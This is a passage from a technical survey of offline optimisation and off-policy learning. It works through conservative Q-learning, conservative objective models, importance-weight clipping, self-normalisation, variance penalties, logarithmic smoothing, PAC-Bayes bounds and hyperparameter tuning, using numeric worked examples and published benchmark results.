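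For a single decision with one value per setting, setting the slope of this loss to zero gives

$$\hat Q(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right),$$

where μ is the softmax of Q̂. Settings that the old system chose less often than μ does lose value, and the others gain a little. In the five-setting log at α = 0.01, B scores 0.543, C 0.533, A 0.507, D 0.393 and E 0.325, so the search picks B. At α = 0.004, E still leads with 0.548. The formula contains logging probabilities but no trial counts, so α should fall as the log grows, as with the KL and chi-squared temperatures.

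Kumar and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns the value of a policy. If the policy π under evaluation takes the place of μ, averaging the formula over π's choices gives

$$\hat V_{\text{CQL}}(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) - \alpha\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta).$$

For one decision, CQL therefore amounts to a chi-squared penalty on the policy. If α is large enough, the penalised estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value. For the policy that always picks E, χ² is 249, and α = 0.002 reduces the estimate from 0.75 to 0.252, below the true 0.30. The bound applies to the policy's average, not to each setting. In this example, A's estimate rises from 0.500 to 0.502, just above its true rate. CQL also leaves the logging policy's estimate at 0.517, slightly above the true value of 0.514.

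With neural networks and a practical α, CQL can still overestimate, as it did in the HalfCheetah test described earlier. Liu and colleagues recently gave the first guarantee for CQL on problems too large for a table of values. They assume that the log covers the best policy, and that the network can represent both the optimal values and the result of one update to any value function it can represent. Their analysis also includes a regularising term on the policy.

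### Conservative models for direct search over designs

In offline model-based optimisation, a setting is a design, such as a DNA sequence or the body of a robot. Researchers fit a model to past designs and scores, search it for better designs and then build or simulate a small batch. Conservative objective models (COMs), which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply the idea behind CQL to this search. During training, the method takes logged designs and moves them uphill on the current model for a few steps. It then lowers the model's predictions at the points x⁺ it has reached:

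$$\min_{\hat r}\;\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[(\hat r(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{x^+}[\hat r(x^+)] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[\hat r(x)]\big).$$

As the model changes, so do the points that the ascent reaches, and training repeats the process.

In the straight-line example, training with logged settings spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 and one uphill step of size 0.1 gives a slope of 1.6/(1 + 30α). At α = 0.1, the slope is 0.4, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary line. Four search steps from x = 0.4 then end at 0.56, where the true value is 0.99. On the ordinary line, they reach the limit of 1, where the true value is 0. But the correction makes the model less accurate within the log. At x = 0.4 it predicts 0.87, while the measured value is 0.96. The line still slopes upwards, so a long enough search would still reach x = 1.

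In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran COMs and ten other methods on Design-Bench, a standard set of design problems. Each method's score, where higher is better, was the true value of the best of its 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Best in log | Plain gradient ascent | Minimum of an ensemble | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
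| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.399 | 0.896 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 0.483 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.653 | 0.633 |

On the two robot tasks, plain ascent did worse than reusing the best logged design, and COMs fixed this. On the other four tasks, plain ascent scored slightly higher than COMs. Scoring only the best of 128 designs hides much of the harm from overestimation, because the other 127 can be bad without lowering the score. Someone who will deploy a single setting needs more protection than one would infer from these scores.

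### Sharpness, sensitivity and distribution matching

COMs correct the model only near the points that their short ascent reaches. Dao and colleagues wanted a regulariser that did not depend on the search method. Their 2024 method, BOSS, measures sensitivity, the probability that a small random change to the model's weights shifts its average prediction over the log by more than a threshold. Training minimises the usual error plus a multiple of this probability, while a second optimiser searches for the most disruptive kind of random change.

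Their later method, IGNITE, from *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), replaces the probability with the largest shift that any weight change of length ρ can cause. This is the model's sharpness. For small ρ it is approximately

$$\rho\,\Big\|\nabla_{\omega}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat r(x;\omega)\big]\Big\|,$$

where ω stands for the weights. IGNITE keeps it below a limit by raising the weight of the penalty whenever the model exceeds that limit. The argument is that if the true function lies within distance ρ of the fitted one, and predictions barely change over that distance, then the fitted function must be close to the truth.

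Dao and colleagues added each regulariser to 11 existing methods. BOSS improved the score in 56 of 66 cases and lowered it in three, and IGNITE improved it in 35 of 44 and lowered it in four. The improved cases gained on average 2.1 points with BOSS and 1.9 with IGNITE, where a point is 0.01 on the scale above. Without one gain of 30 points, the BOSS average is 1.6. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. When added to COMs, IGNITE raised the two robot scores by at most 0.4 points and lowered the two DNA scores by at most 0.7.

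Neither measure directly detects where data are scarce. In a model with one average per setting, a change in the weights shifts the average prediction by the same amount whatever the fitted rates are. Both penalties are therefore constant, and E still ranks first. The same is true of the straight-line model. Any benefit must come from how weights interact in a neural network, and the theory behind IGNITE assumes a kind of curvature that linear models lack. The timing of the benefit is consistent with a flatter model. In tests with COMs and plain ascent, BOSS lowered scores early in the search and raised them after more steps, when the search had moved further from the log.

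Distribution matching compares the whole batch of proposals with the log. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) introduced one such method, DynAMO, in *Diversity By Design*. It uses a KL penalty to keep the proposals close to the logged designs, giving more weight to logged designs with high scores. It also trains a second network, the source critic, to score logged designs above proposed ones, and constrains the critic's average scores for the two groups to stay close. They tested DynAMO with several search methods on six tasks. The table shows how far the best of 128 proposed designs exceeded the best logged one, in points averaged over the tasks.

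| Search method | No correction | COMs | DynAMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.8 | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| Adam (adaptive gradient ascent) | 0.5 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| CMA-ES | 14.4 | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation (expected improvement) | 18.7 | 17.9 | 20.7 |

COMs lower the objective along the path that gradient ascent would take. They helped both gradient methods but halved the gain from CMA-ES, which does not follow the gradient. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the designs it has scored so far, did better on the uncorrected objective than gradient ascent did with any correction in the table. The choice of search method therefore mattered at least as much as the correction. DynAMO also kept the proposals varied: with gradient ascent, their diversity was 28 points above that of the logged designs, whereas plain ascent was 53 points below. DynAMO's median design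 was less competitive, which matters if a practitioner can test only a few.

### What a fixed log can teach

No correction works on some problems, because the log lacks the information that the search needs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs by Eric Balkanski and colleagues about problems that are easy to optimise when the objective is known and easy to learn in the usual sense, that a modest number of samples gives accurate predictions for most designs. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm with a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The best design depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the values of most designs reveal almost nothing about the critical part of that grouping. A model can therefore predict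 nearly all of these values well without helping to find the best design.

Qian and colleagues propose instead that the model must be accurate at every point the optimiser evaluates while searching it. They prove that this is enough for three combinations of problem and algorithm. One is greedy selection, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the item with the largest predicted gain, applied to objectives in which each item adds less as the set grows. For a set of ten items, their formula guarantees 65% of the best possible value if the predictions along the search path are exact, 59% if they are within 1% and 30% if they are within 10%. However, the path depends on the fitted model, so nobody can check in advance that the log covers it.

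UGTL tries to make the search follow paths that the log supports. It links logged designs into sequences of increasing score, guided by a model that accounts for uncertainty, and trains a diffusion model to generate such sequences. On five Design-Bench tasks, it had the best average rank of 25 methods, but that average was 3.1, so other methods often beat it on individual tasks.

In sequential problems, even good knowledge of the optimal values may not be enough. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which a first choice leads, through one of many intermediate states, to one of two final states. In the safe final state, the logged action earns 1. In the risky one, the logged action earns nothing, one untried action earns 1 and another loses 2. The best possible final reward is 1 in both states, so the learner cannot tell from the optimal values there which first choice to make. The only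 other clue in the rewards is that the choice leading to the safe state immediately earns Δ more. Detecting that difference takes about 1/Δ² trials, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. The learner can also find the answer by matching up the intermediate states, but if there are very many of them this takes even longer. Even though the log covers the best policy throughout and only four value functions are possible, the learner loses about 0.5 on average until it can tell the two first choices apart.

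## Correcting objectives built on importance weights

An importance-weighted estimate needs no reward model, so it cannot extend a false trend beyond the logged data as the straight-line model did. But a few logged trials can carry most of the weight, and a search can raise a policy's score by changing which trials count. The usual corrections shrink large weights, divide by their total or penalise their variance. Several depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, and some still let the search pick setting E.

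### Why an unbiased estimate does not protect a search

For a policy that always picks E, each trial of E has a weight of 250, so each success adds 0.25 to the estimate. Over many logs the estimate averages E's true success rate of 0.30, but in a single log it can exceed 1. If the old system happened to try E more often and got five successes, the predicted success rate would be 1.25.

A policy search has only one log and returns the policy that scores highest on it. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill point out that the optimiser can exploit the estimate's errors in that log even when the estimate is unbiased for every policy, meaning correct on average over many logs.

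### Clipping

Clipping puts a ceiling M on the weights:

$$\hat V_M(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(w_i, M)\,r_i.$$

With M = 20, E's three successes count for 20 each, and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.06. Among policies that always pick one setting, the search now chooses C, which has a true value of 0.52. It chooses E again if M is above 183.

Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that a success earns 0 and a failure earns −1, changes the result even though it doesn't change which setting is best.

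| Setting | Unclipped score | Clipped at 20 | Clipped at 20, rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

E now scores highest, at −0.02, although its true value on this scale is −0.70. Clipping pulls every contribution towards zero. This can only lower a score when rewards are non-negative, so clipping is pessimistic in that case. When rewards are negative, however, clipping removes losses, and removes the most from the settings with the least data. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale rewards before clipping to run from 0 for the worst possible reward to 1 for the best.

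A search over mixtures can also avoid the ceiling. If the policy picks E at most 8% of the time, E's weight doesn't exceed 20, and each choice of E still counts at the full 0.75. The best-scoring mixture is 8% E and 92% C, with a predicted value of 0.566 and a true value of 0.502, which is worse than the logging policy. Another form of clipping avoids this by setting a minimum of 1/M on the logging probability instead of a ceiling on the weight. The scores in the table stay the same, but the estimate remains linear in the policy's probabilities, so the search picks C alone.

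If the ceiling M on the weights is too low, the search returns to the old policy. Aouali gives an example with 100 actions whose success rates fall evenly from 10% to 0.1%. The old system picks action 50, which has a rate of 5.1%, 95% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other actions. Setting M = 100 cuts the best action's weight from 1,980 to 100, which lowers its expected score to 0.5%, below action 50's 5.1%. Choosing action 50 may still be reasonable, because each of the other actions has only about 25 of the 50,000 trials.

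Aouali's alternative, exponential smoothing, divides by β(a | x)^α with α between 0 and 1, so the correction has no sharp threshold. At α = 0.9, B scores 0.479, A 0.475 and E 0.432. Researchers who propose such methods often test each one with its own penalty, which makes it hard to tell whether the method or the penalty helped. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, compared several ways of shrinking weights under the same penalty and found that the standard ones work well, contrary to common belief.

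### Propensity overfitting

The logging probability of a choice is also called its propensity. Swaminathan and Joachims's second 2015 paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, used the term "propensity overfitting" for a search that raises its score through the weights themselves, regardless of what the rewards show about the settings.

Their example has k contexts and k possible choices. The matching choice earns 2 and any other earns 1, and the old system chooses at random. If k = 100 and no context appears twice in the log, a policy that repeats every logged choice gives each trial a weight of 100. Its predicted value is therefore at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. The coin-toss policy's predicted value of 3 is a smaller overestimate of the same kind.

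Lowering all rewards by 2 makes them 0 or −1, which reverses the incentive. A policy that avoids every logged choice now scores 0, the same as the best policy. The objective favours policies that copy the log when rewards are positive and policies that avoid it when rewards are negative. In both cases the average weight moves away from 1, its expected value.

### Self-normalisation and baselines

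The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This estimate is a weighted average of logged rewards, so it always lies within their range. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's score by 1 and doesn't change the ranking. In the coin-toss example, the copying policy's score falls from 3 to the correct 1.5. On several classification problems, Swaminathan and Joachims found that learning with this estimate consistently beat learning with the ordinary one.

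Self-normalisation leaves E's score at 0.75, because the four weights of 250 already add up to 1,000. It also doesn't stop the search from dropping trials. In the coin-toss example, a policy gets the top score of 2 if it matches at least one logged trial of action 2 and no trial of action 1. In all the other contexts where the coin chose action 2, the policy can wrongly choose action 1 without lowering its score.

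A baseline is an alternative to dividing. It subtracts a constant b from each reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_b(\pi) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(r_i - b).$$

This estimate is unbiased for any baseline b fixed in advance. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that in large logs, self-normalisation behaves like a baseline equal to the policy's true value. The baseline that minimises the estimate's variance is Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which usually differs from the true value. For a policy spread evenly over the five settings, the true value is 0.454 and the best baseline is 0.32. The standard error is 0.065 without correction, 0.056 with self-normalisation and 0.054 with the best baseline.

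The gain is small here, and Jeunen still considers self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs. The theorem also concerns evaluating one fixed policy. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) cites earlier proofs that, when searching over policies, self-normalisation is equivalent to using some baseline. Neither self-normalisation nor a baseline changes E's score, because the weights of the policy that always picks E average exactly 1 and b cancels out.

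### Variance penalties

A variance penalty lowers the score of policies with noisy estimates. Swaminathan and Joachims maximise

$$\hat V_M(\pi) - z\,\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(u)}{n}}, \qquad u_i = \min(w_i, M)\,r_i.$$

The square root is the standard error of the clipped estimate, and z sets how many standard errors to subtract. Without clipping, the standard error is 0.43 for always picking E and 0.04 for always picking B. At z = 1, B scores 0.501, A 0.476, C 0.469 and E 0.318. Among policies that always pick one setting, the search chooses B for any z from about 0.54 to 2.7.

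Unlike the lower confidence bound for each setting, this penalty applies to the whole policy, and mixing settings reduces the standard error. If the search is allowed to mix settings at z = 1, it chooses 71% B, 24% C and 5% E. This mixture has a true value of 0.530.

The penalty comes from a theorem that gives, with high probability, a lower limit on the true value of every policy considered. The limit is the estimated value minus a multiple of the standard error and minus a second term proportional to M/n. With 1,000 trials and M = 20, the second term is about 1.6 at 95% confidence, even in the most favourable case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is uninformative for a log of this size. In practice, the penalty is used in the theorem's form without its guarantee.

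Combining the penalty with self-normalisation solves one problem but can make the penalty too small. The standard error for E is then 0.22, and the search still picks E at z = 1, with a score of 0.533 against 0.511 for B. If E had succeeded in all four trials, its self-normalised standard error would be zero, and no value of z would stop the search from picking it. The ordinary standard error would still be 0.50, because it reflects how rarely E appears in the log.

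### Keeping to actions tried in similar contexts

A variance penalty may also fail to penalise a policy that avoids a small group of patients with bad outcomes, because dropping a few trials barely changes the variance. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill instead restrict which actions the policy can take in each context. An action is eligible in context x only if the log contains a trial of it in a context within distance d of x. Their algorithm, POELA, sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities after each step of the search.

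The restriction works by keeping some weight on every part of the log. If the policy's probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance between contexts, the weights of the trials within distance d of any logged context add up to at least 1 − dLK, where K is the number of actions. With 25 actions, this bound is positive only if dL is below 0.04.

They tested POELA on the tumour-treatment simulator described earlier, using the same 0-to-100 scale. The observed measurements fully determine what happens next in one version of the simulator but not in another. They compared POELA with importance-weighted methods that used a variance penalty or a minimum logging probability.

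| Method | True value, partial information | True value, full information |
|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95.9 | 89.5 |
| Minimum logging probability | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Variance penalty | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| Pessimistic value function (PQL) | 19.6 | 100.0 |

POELA's own estimates were 1.3 points too low in the first version and 5.1 points too high in the second. PQL learns a value function, which assumes complete measurements. It was nearly perfect with complete measurements but failed with incomplete ones.

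On hospital records of sepsis patients, POELA had an estimated value of 92.3, compared with 90.2 and 86.9 for the same two importance-weighted methods and 81.1 for the clinicians. These figures are weaker evidence because they are themselves importance-weighted estimates, and the 95% intervals for POELA and the closest method overlap. Eligibility also does not depend on how many trials an action has. In the five-setting log, which has no contexts, E is eligible.

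### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, looked for the estimate that gives the tightest lower limit on a policy's value. For rewards between 0 and 1, their answer is

$$\hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\big(1+\lambda\,w_i\,r_i\big).$$

At λ = 0 this is the ordinary estimate. A larger λ shrinks big contributions much more than small ones. With λ = 1/√n, about 0.032 for the five-setting log, a success on E counts for 69 instead of 250, while a success on B counts for 3.17 instead of 3.33. The scores are then 0.513 for B, 0.487 for A, 0.463 for C, 0.276 for D and 0.207 for E, so the search picks B among single settings.

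For one policy chosen in advance, the true value is at least V̂_LS − log(1/δ)/(λn) with probability 1 − δ. For the bound to hold for m candidate policies at once, log(m/δ) replaces log(1/δ). The subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest V̂_LS also has the highest lower bound, and no separate penalty is needed. For five candidates at 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.146 and the lower bound for B is 0.368.

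Like clipping, the method needs non-negative rewards. If rewards are 0 and −1, a failure on E would require the logarithm of 1 − 0.032 × 250 = −7, which is undefined. The method also can't be applied to doubly robust estimates, which weight the errors of a reward model, because those errors can be negative.

Sakhi and colleagues tested policy selection in 110 scenarios built from 11 classification datasets. In each scenario, the four candidates were the logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log. Selection by the ordinary or self-normalised estimate sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy, but selection by the pessimistic rules never did. Among these rules, logarithmic smoothing picked the best policy most often, at about the same rate as the self-normalised estimate.

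### What the PAC-Bayes bound promises

A search may range over infinitely many policies, so a limit that covers a finite list is not enough. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") handles this by treating a policy as a lottery Q over fixed rules, each of which always makes the same choice in the same context. A reference lottery P, chosen before anyone looks at the log, usually reproduces the logging policy. The bound of Sakhi and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

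$$V(\pi_Q) \;\ge\; \hat V_{\text{lin}}(\pi_Q) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

V̂_lin is a version of the smoothed estimate that is linear in the policy. It applies the logarithm to λr/β and multiplies the result by π. It gives each single setting the same score as the smoothed estimate does.

If δ is 0.05 and the old system produced many logs of the same size, then in at least 95% of them every policy would be worth at least its guaranteed value. This includes the policy that a search picks because of lucky results, which a guarantee for one policy fixed in advance would not cover. The 95% guarantee assumes that the recorded probabilities are right, that future contexts resemble the logged ones, and that nobody tuned λ or P on the same log.

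A one-sided bound of this kind can be valid but useless. For example, a score of zero for every policy would satisfy it, as Aouali and colleagues note in terms of costs. Sakhi and colleagues therefore also limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, and that limit depends on how well the log covers the best policy.

The bound also amounts to a KL penalty with a temperature of 1/(λn). In the five-setting log the temperature is 0.032, and the policy with the highest guaranteed value picks B 52% of the time, A 45% and C 3%. Its true value is 0.526, but its guaranteed value is only 0.40, so 1,000 trials are too few to certify any improvement on the old system. A KL penalty of the same strength on the unsmoothed estimates would pick E 84% of the time.

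In 200 learning scenarios with larger logs, policies trained on this bound achieved on average 37% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, and the bound guaranteed 26%. Implicit exploration, an earlier method that adds a constant to the logging probability, produced policies with about the same true value but guaranteed less improvement.

### Learning across repeated deployments

Companies often deploy a learned policy, log its choices and train again. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the bound to this case. The method pools all the logs and computes each trial's importance weight from the probabilities of the policy that was running at the time. The guarantee holds for all the rounds at once, even though each policy depends on earlier data.

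They also adjust the estimate to measure improvement over the average of the past policies. The noise in this difference can shrink to zero as those policies approach the best one, so learning speeds up. The proof assumes that every policy gives the best action at least some minimum probability, and that the best action is clearly better than the second best in at least some contexts.

Their experiments kept the total number of trials fixed and varied only the number of deployments. The correct label earned a reward 80% of the time and any other label 20%. The table shows average reward.

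| Dataset | Deployments | Original estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

New data from better policies helped far more than the adjustment did. This option is open only to those who can deploy intermediate policies.

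### Zero probabilities and continuous settings

The earlier policy picks B 80% of the time and F, a setting the old system never tried, the other 20%. The ordinary estimate counts each choice of F as 0, so it gives 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.432. This is suitably pessimistic when rewards are non-negative, but when rewards are 0 and −1, a value of 0 amounts to assuming that F always succeeds. The self-normalised estimate ignores F and gives 0.54. A practitioner can avoid both problems by restricting the policy to settings in the log, or can use a reward model for F and accept its assumptions.

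On a continuous scale, every exact setting has zero probability, so the weight is a ratio of probability densities. In the straight-line example, the old system spread its choices evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a density of 5. For a bell-shaped policy centred on 0.3, the largest weight is 0.8 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 8 if it is 0.01. Narrowing the policy therefore makes its estimate depend on fewer trials.

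For a narrow policy centred on x = 1, far outside the logged data, the ordinary estimate is close to 0, which is about right. The self-normalised estimate is about 0.96, because it divides the tiny weights by their sum, so the trials with the largest weights, those near x = 0.4, dominate the average.

Dividing the scale into buckets makes the weights ordinary probabilities again. In *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020) found that simple versions perform poorly because they lose the differences within each bucket and the right bucket size is hard to choose. They instead build the policy on a joint representation of contexts and settings, which keeps the scale continuous. They also replace ordinary clipping with a smooth form. Under ordinary clipping, a trial whose weight exceeds the ceiling has no effect on the slope,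 so a gradient search gets no information from it.

### Blending in a model of the environment

Thomas and Brunskill argue that a better estimate can make a penalty unnecessary. Their estimator, MAGIC, combines a range of estimates, from one based entirely on an approximate model of the environment to one based on importance weights, with the model as a correction. MAGIC mixes these to minimise the predicted mean squared error, so it relies mainly on the model for policies far from the logged ones.

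They tested this on simulated online advertising. The system holds a list of numbers describing a visitor's likely interests, picks an advertisement, receives a reward of 1 for a click and updates the list. The approximate model had the exact update rule but only a rough, hand-made estimate of the chance of a click. The logs came from choosing advertisements at random. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

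With eight logged episodes, the search already found policies significantly better than the best policy according to the model alone. It also outperformed a version of the search whose importance-weighted estimate used the model only as a correction, and a standard value-function method that ignored the model and needed far more data to match its results. With two or four episodes, the search did worse than the model's policy, probably because MAGIC had too little data to identify the more reliable estimate, but it still outperformed both other methods.

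The experiment favours blending because its model was built to be mostly right. Where the log has little data, MAGIC relies on the model and reproduces its errors. If the model were the straight line fitted between 0.2 and 0.4, the blend would rely on it most at x = 1, where its error is largest. A good model can therefore replace a penalty, but this usually fails when the model is fitted only to the sparse log.

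### Very large action spaces

With hundreds of thousands of actions, the search may fail to find the maximum of any of these estimates, because the slope for each action under a softmax policy is proportional to the action's current probability. If the policy starts by giving a million actions equal probability, a good action has a slope of about a millionth of its advantage. Aouali proves that a gradient search on importance-weighted objectives can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and that the number of false peaks can grow exponentially.

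Aouali's alternative is a weighted form of behaviour cloning, which maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(r_i,\beta_i)\,\log\pi(a_i\mid x_i),$$

where βᵢ is the logging probability of the recorded choice and g is a positive weight, such as the reward itself. For a softmax policy whose scores are linear in its parameters, this objective has no false peaks.

He compared the two families on three recommendation datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and one million items. Small changes to the batch size or learning rate could ruin the results of the importance-weighted objectives. The cloning objectives were stable and learned better policies on all three datasets. Restricting the policy to actions in the log made ordinary importance weighting much more stable, because it left fewer actions to search.

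The advantage comes from easier optimisation. In the five-setting log, where any search can find the maximum, cloning with g = r gives each setting a probability proportional to β(a) times its logged success rate. The resulting policy has a true value of 0.515, barely above the logging policy's 0.514. These objectives also do not estimate a policy's value, so a practitioner needs a separate estimate to decide whether to deploy the trained policy.

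## Setting the strength of regularisation and testing the result

Every fix described so far has a strength that someone must set, such as a temperature, a number of standard errors or a ceiling on the weights. Choosing the strength that maximises the learned objective does not work, because the predicted value is highest with no penalty. Held-out data are a better guide, but a long search can overfit those too. It is safer to compare a few strengths using a cautious estimate on separate data, then run a small live test.

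### Why the learned objective favours the weakest penalty

Let π₁ be the policy that maximises V̂ − τ₁c, where c is the penalty, and let π₂ be the one that maximises V̂ − τ₂c, with τ₂ larger than τ₁. Each policy scores at least as high as the other at its own temperature:

$$\hat V(\pi_1)-\tau_1 c(\pi_1)\ge \hat V(\pi_2)-\tau_1 c(\pi_2),\qquad \hat V(\pi_2)-\tau_2 c(\pi_2)\ge \hat V(\pi_1)-\tau_2 c(\pi_1).$$

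Adding the two inequalities gives (τ₂ − τ₁)(c(π₁) − c(π₂)) ≥ 0, so c(π₁) ≥ c(π₂). The first inequality then shows that V̂(π₁) ≥ V̂(π₂). Weakening the penalty therefore never lowers the predicted value, for any log.

With the chi-squared penalty on the five-setting log, the predicted value rises from 0.523 at τ = 0.1 to 0.562 at τ = 0.01 and 0.750 with no penalty. The true value peaks near τ = 0.017 and falls as τ decreases further. Neither the predicted value nor the highest penalised score can be used to choose τ, because both keep rising as τ falls.

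### Overfitting the validation data

The usual remedy in machine learning is to fit each candidate on one part of the data and score it on another. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested this on simulated logs with ten actions and rewards of 0 or 1. They fitted a reward model to 1,000 trials and turned its predictions into a softmax policy. An automatic search tried 1,000 combinations of reward model type, model settings and softmax temperature, and scored each by importance weighting on another 1,000 trials. The search started from the logging policy and would replace it only with a candidate that scored higher.

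The search had two problems. In the first, "optimistic bias", the validation score kept rising while the true value lagged far behind. With a moderately good logging policy, the search greatly improved the score but left the true value almost unchanged. In the second, "unsafe behaviour", the search replaced a logging policy that already earned 97% of the best achievable value with a substantially worse one. To someone with only the log, this would have looked like a large improvement.

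Each validation score was unbiased for its own candidate, but the search picked the highest of 1,000 scores, which tends to be too high because of the optimiser's curse. The paper gives a bound for a fixed list of 1,000 candidates and 1,000 validation trials. If each trial contributes between 0 and 1, the winning score exceeds the best achievable value by at most 0.07, with 95% confidence. With importance weights of up to 20, each trial can contribute up to 20 and the limit rises to 1.4, which is too loose to be useful when rewards are 0 or 1.

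A better search algorithm does not necessarily choose a better candidate. Saito and Nomura split the loss in true value into how far the search falls short of the highest validation score, how much more the chosen candidate is overestimated than the truly best one, and a term that doesn't depend on the choice. A stronger search reduces the first part but can increase the second. Their main algorithm, TPE, concentrates on combinations similar to those that have scored well, and it tried more overestimated candidates than random search. With the near-optimal logging policy, TPE reached higher validation scores than random search but lower true values.

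### Two corrections and their effects

Saito and Nomura propose two changes to the search. One replaces the validation score with a lower bound that works like the variance penalty in the previous section, subtracting about 1.28 standard errors at their default setting. The bound assumes that the average weighted reward is roughly normally distributed, which may not be true in small samples. In their simulations, a bound set to exceed the true value 5% of the time did so about that often. Two standard bounds that avoid the assumption never exceeded the true value, but they were much further below it.

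The other change mixes each candidate with the logging policy. After each trial of a new combination, a statistical test compares the candidate with the logging policy. The score s is 1 if the logging policy is significantly better, −1 if it is significantly worse and 0 otherwise. After t of T trials, the logging policy's share of the mixture is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\gamma}\bar s_t,$$

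where α₀ is the starting share and s̄ₜ is the average score so far. Here γ controls how quickly the scores take effect. Suppose α₀ is 0.5, and by the end the logging policy has beaten 40% of the candidates and lost to 10%. Its share is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If it beats every candidate, its share reaches 1 and the search returns the old policy unchanged.

With the near-optimal logging policy, the corrected search avoided the large loss. Mixing accounted for most of the benefit, improving the final true value by 23.6%, compared with 1.6% for the lower bound. This test favours mixing because the old policy was already hard to beat. With a uniformly random logging policy, both the ordinary and the corrected search found much better policies, but the corrected search took longer.

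Saito and Nomura also tested the corrections on 100,000 logged recommendations from a fashion retailer with 240 items. Averaged over five runs, the corrected search reached an estimated click rate of 0.5214%, compared with 0.5199% for the ordinary search. This is a relative improvement of only 0.3%, so the evidence for the corrections comes mainly from the simulations.

### How much tuning matters

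Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies for *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, using ten algorithms on 114 datasets and up to 200 combinations of settings for each pairing. They also ran the original implementations with the published settings on 49 datasets. Tuning raised scores substantially and changed the ranking. IQL, which learns values without evaluating actions missing from the log, overtook BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions like those in the log.

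They then compared the effect of the settings with that of the random seed, which controls chance variation between training runs. The settings caused more variation in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% when outliers were excluded. Repeating one configuration with several seeds is therefore a poor way to check whether its penalty is too weak. In continuous-control tasks, the most influential setting for ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, was the strength of the penalty on its policy. For conservative Q-learning, it was a threshold in the conservative term.

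Most of the improvement on continuous-control tasks came within 25 to 50 tuning trials. But Omi and colleagues scored each policy on 100 episodes in the task's simulator, so their tuning used information that someone working purely offline would not have. A search of the same length that scored policies using only logged data could be much less successful.

Their default settings are more useful to someone with only a log. For each algorithm, they took the best 10% of trials on other environments and used the median of each numerical setting. They tested these defaults on 25 environments left out of this calculation, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the average return in the log. The average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters, was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a standard software library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. Defaults from similar problems are thus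 a good starting point, but the influential settings often differed between environments.

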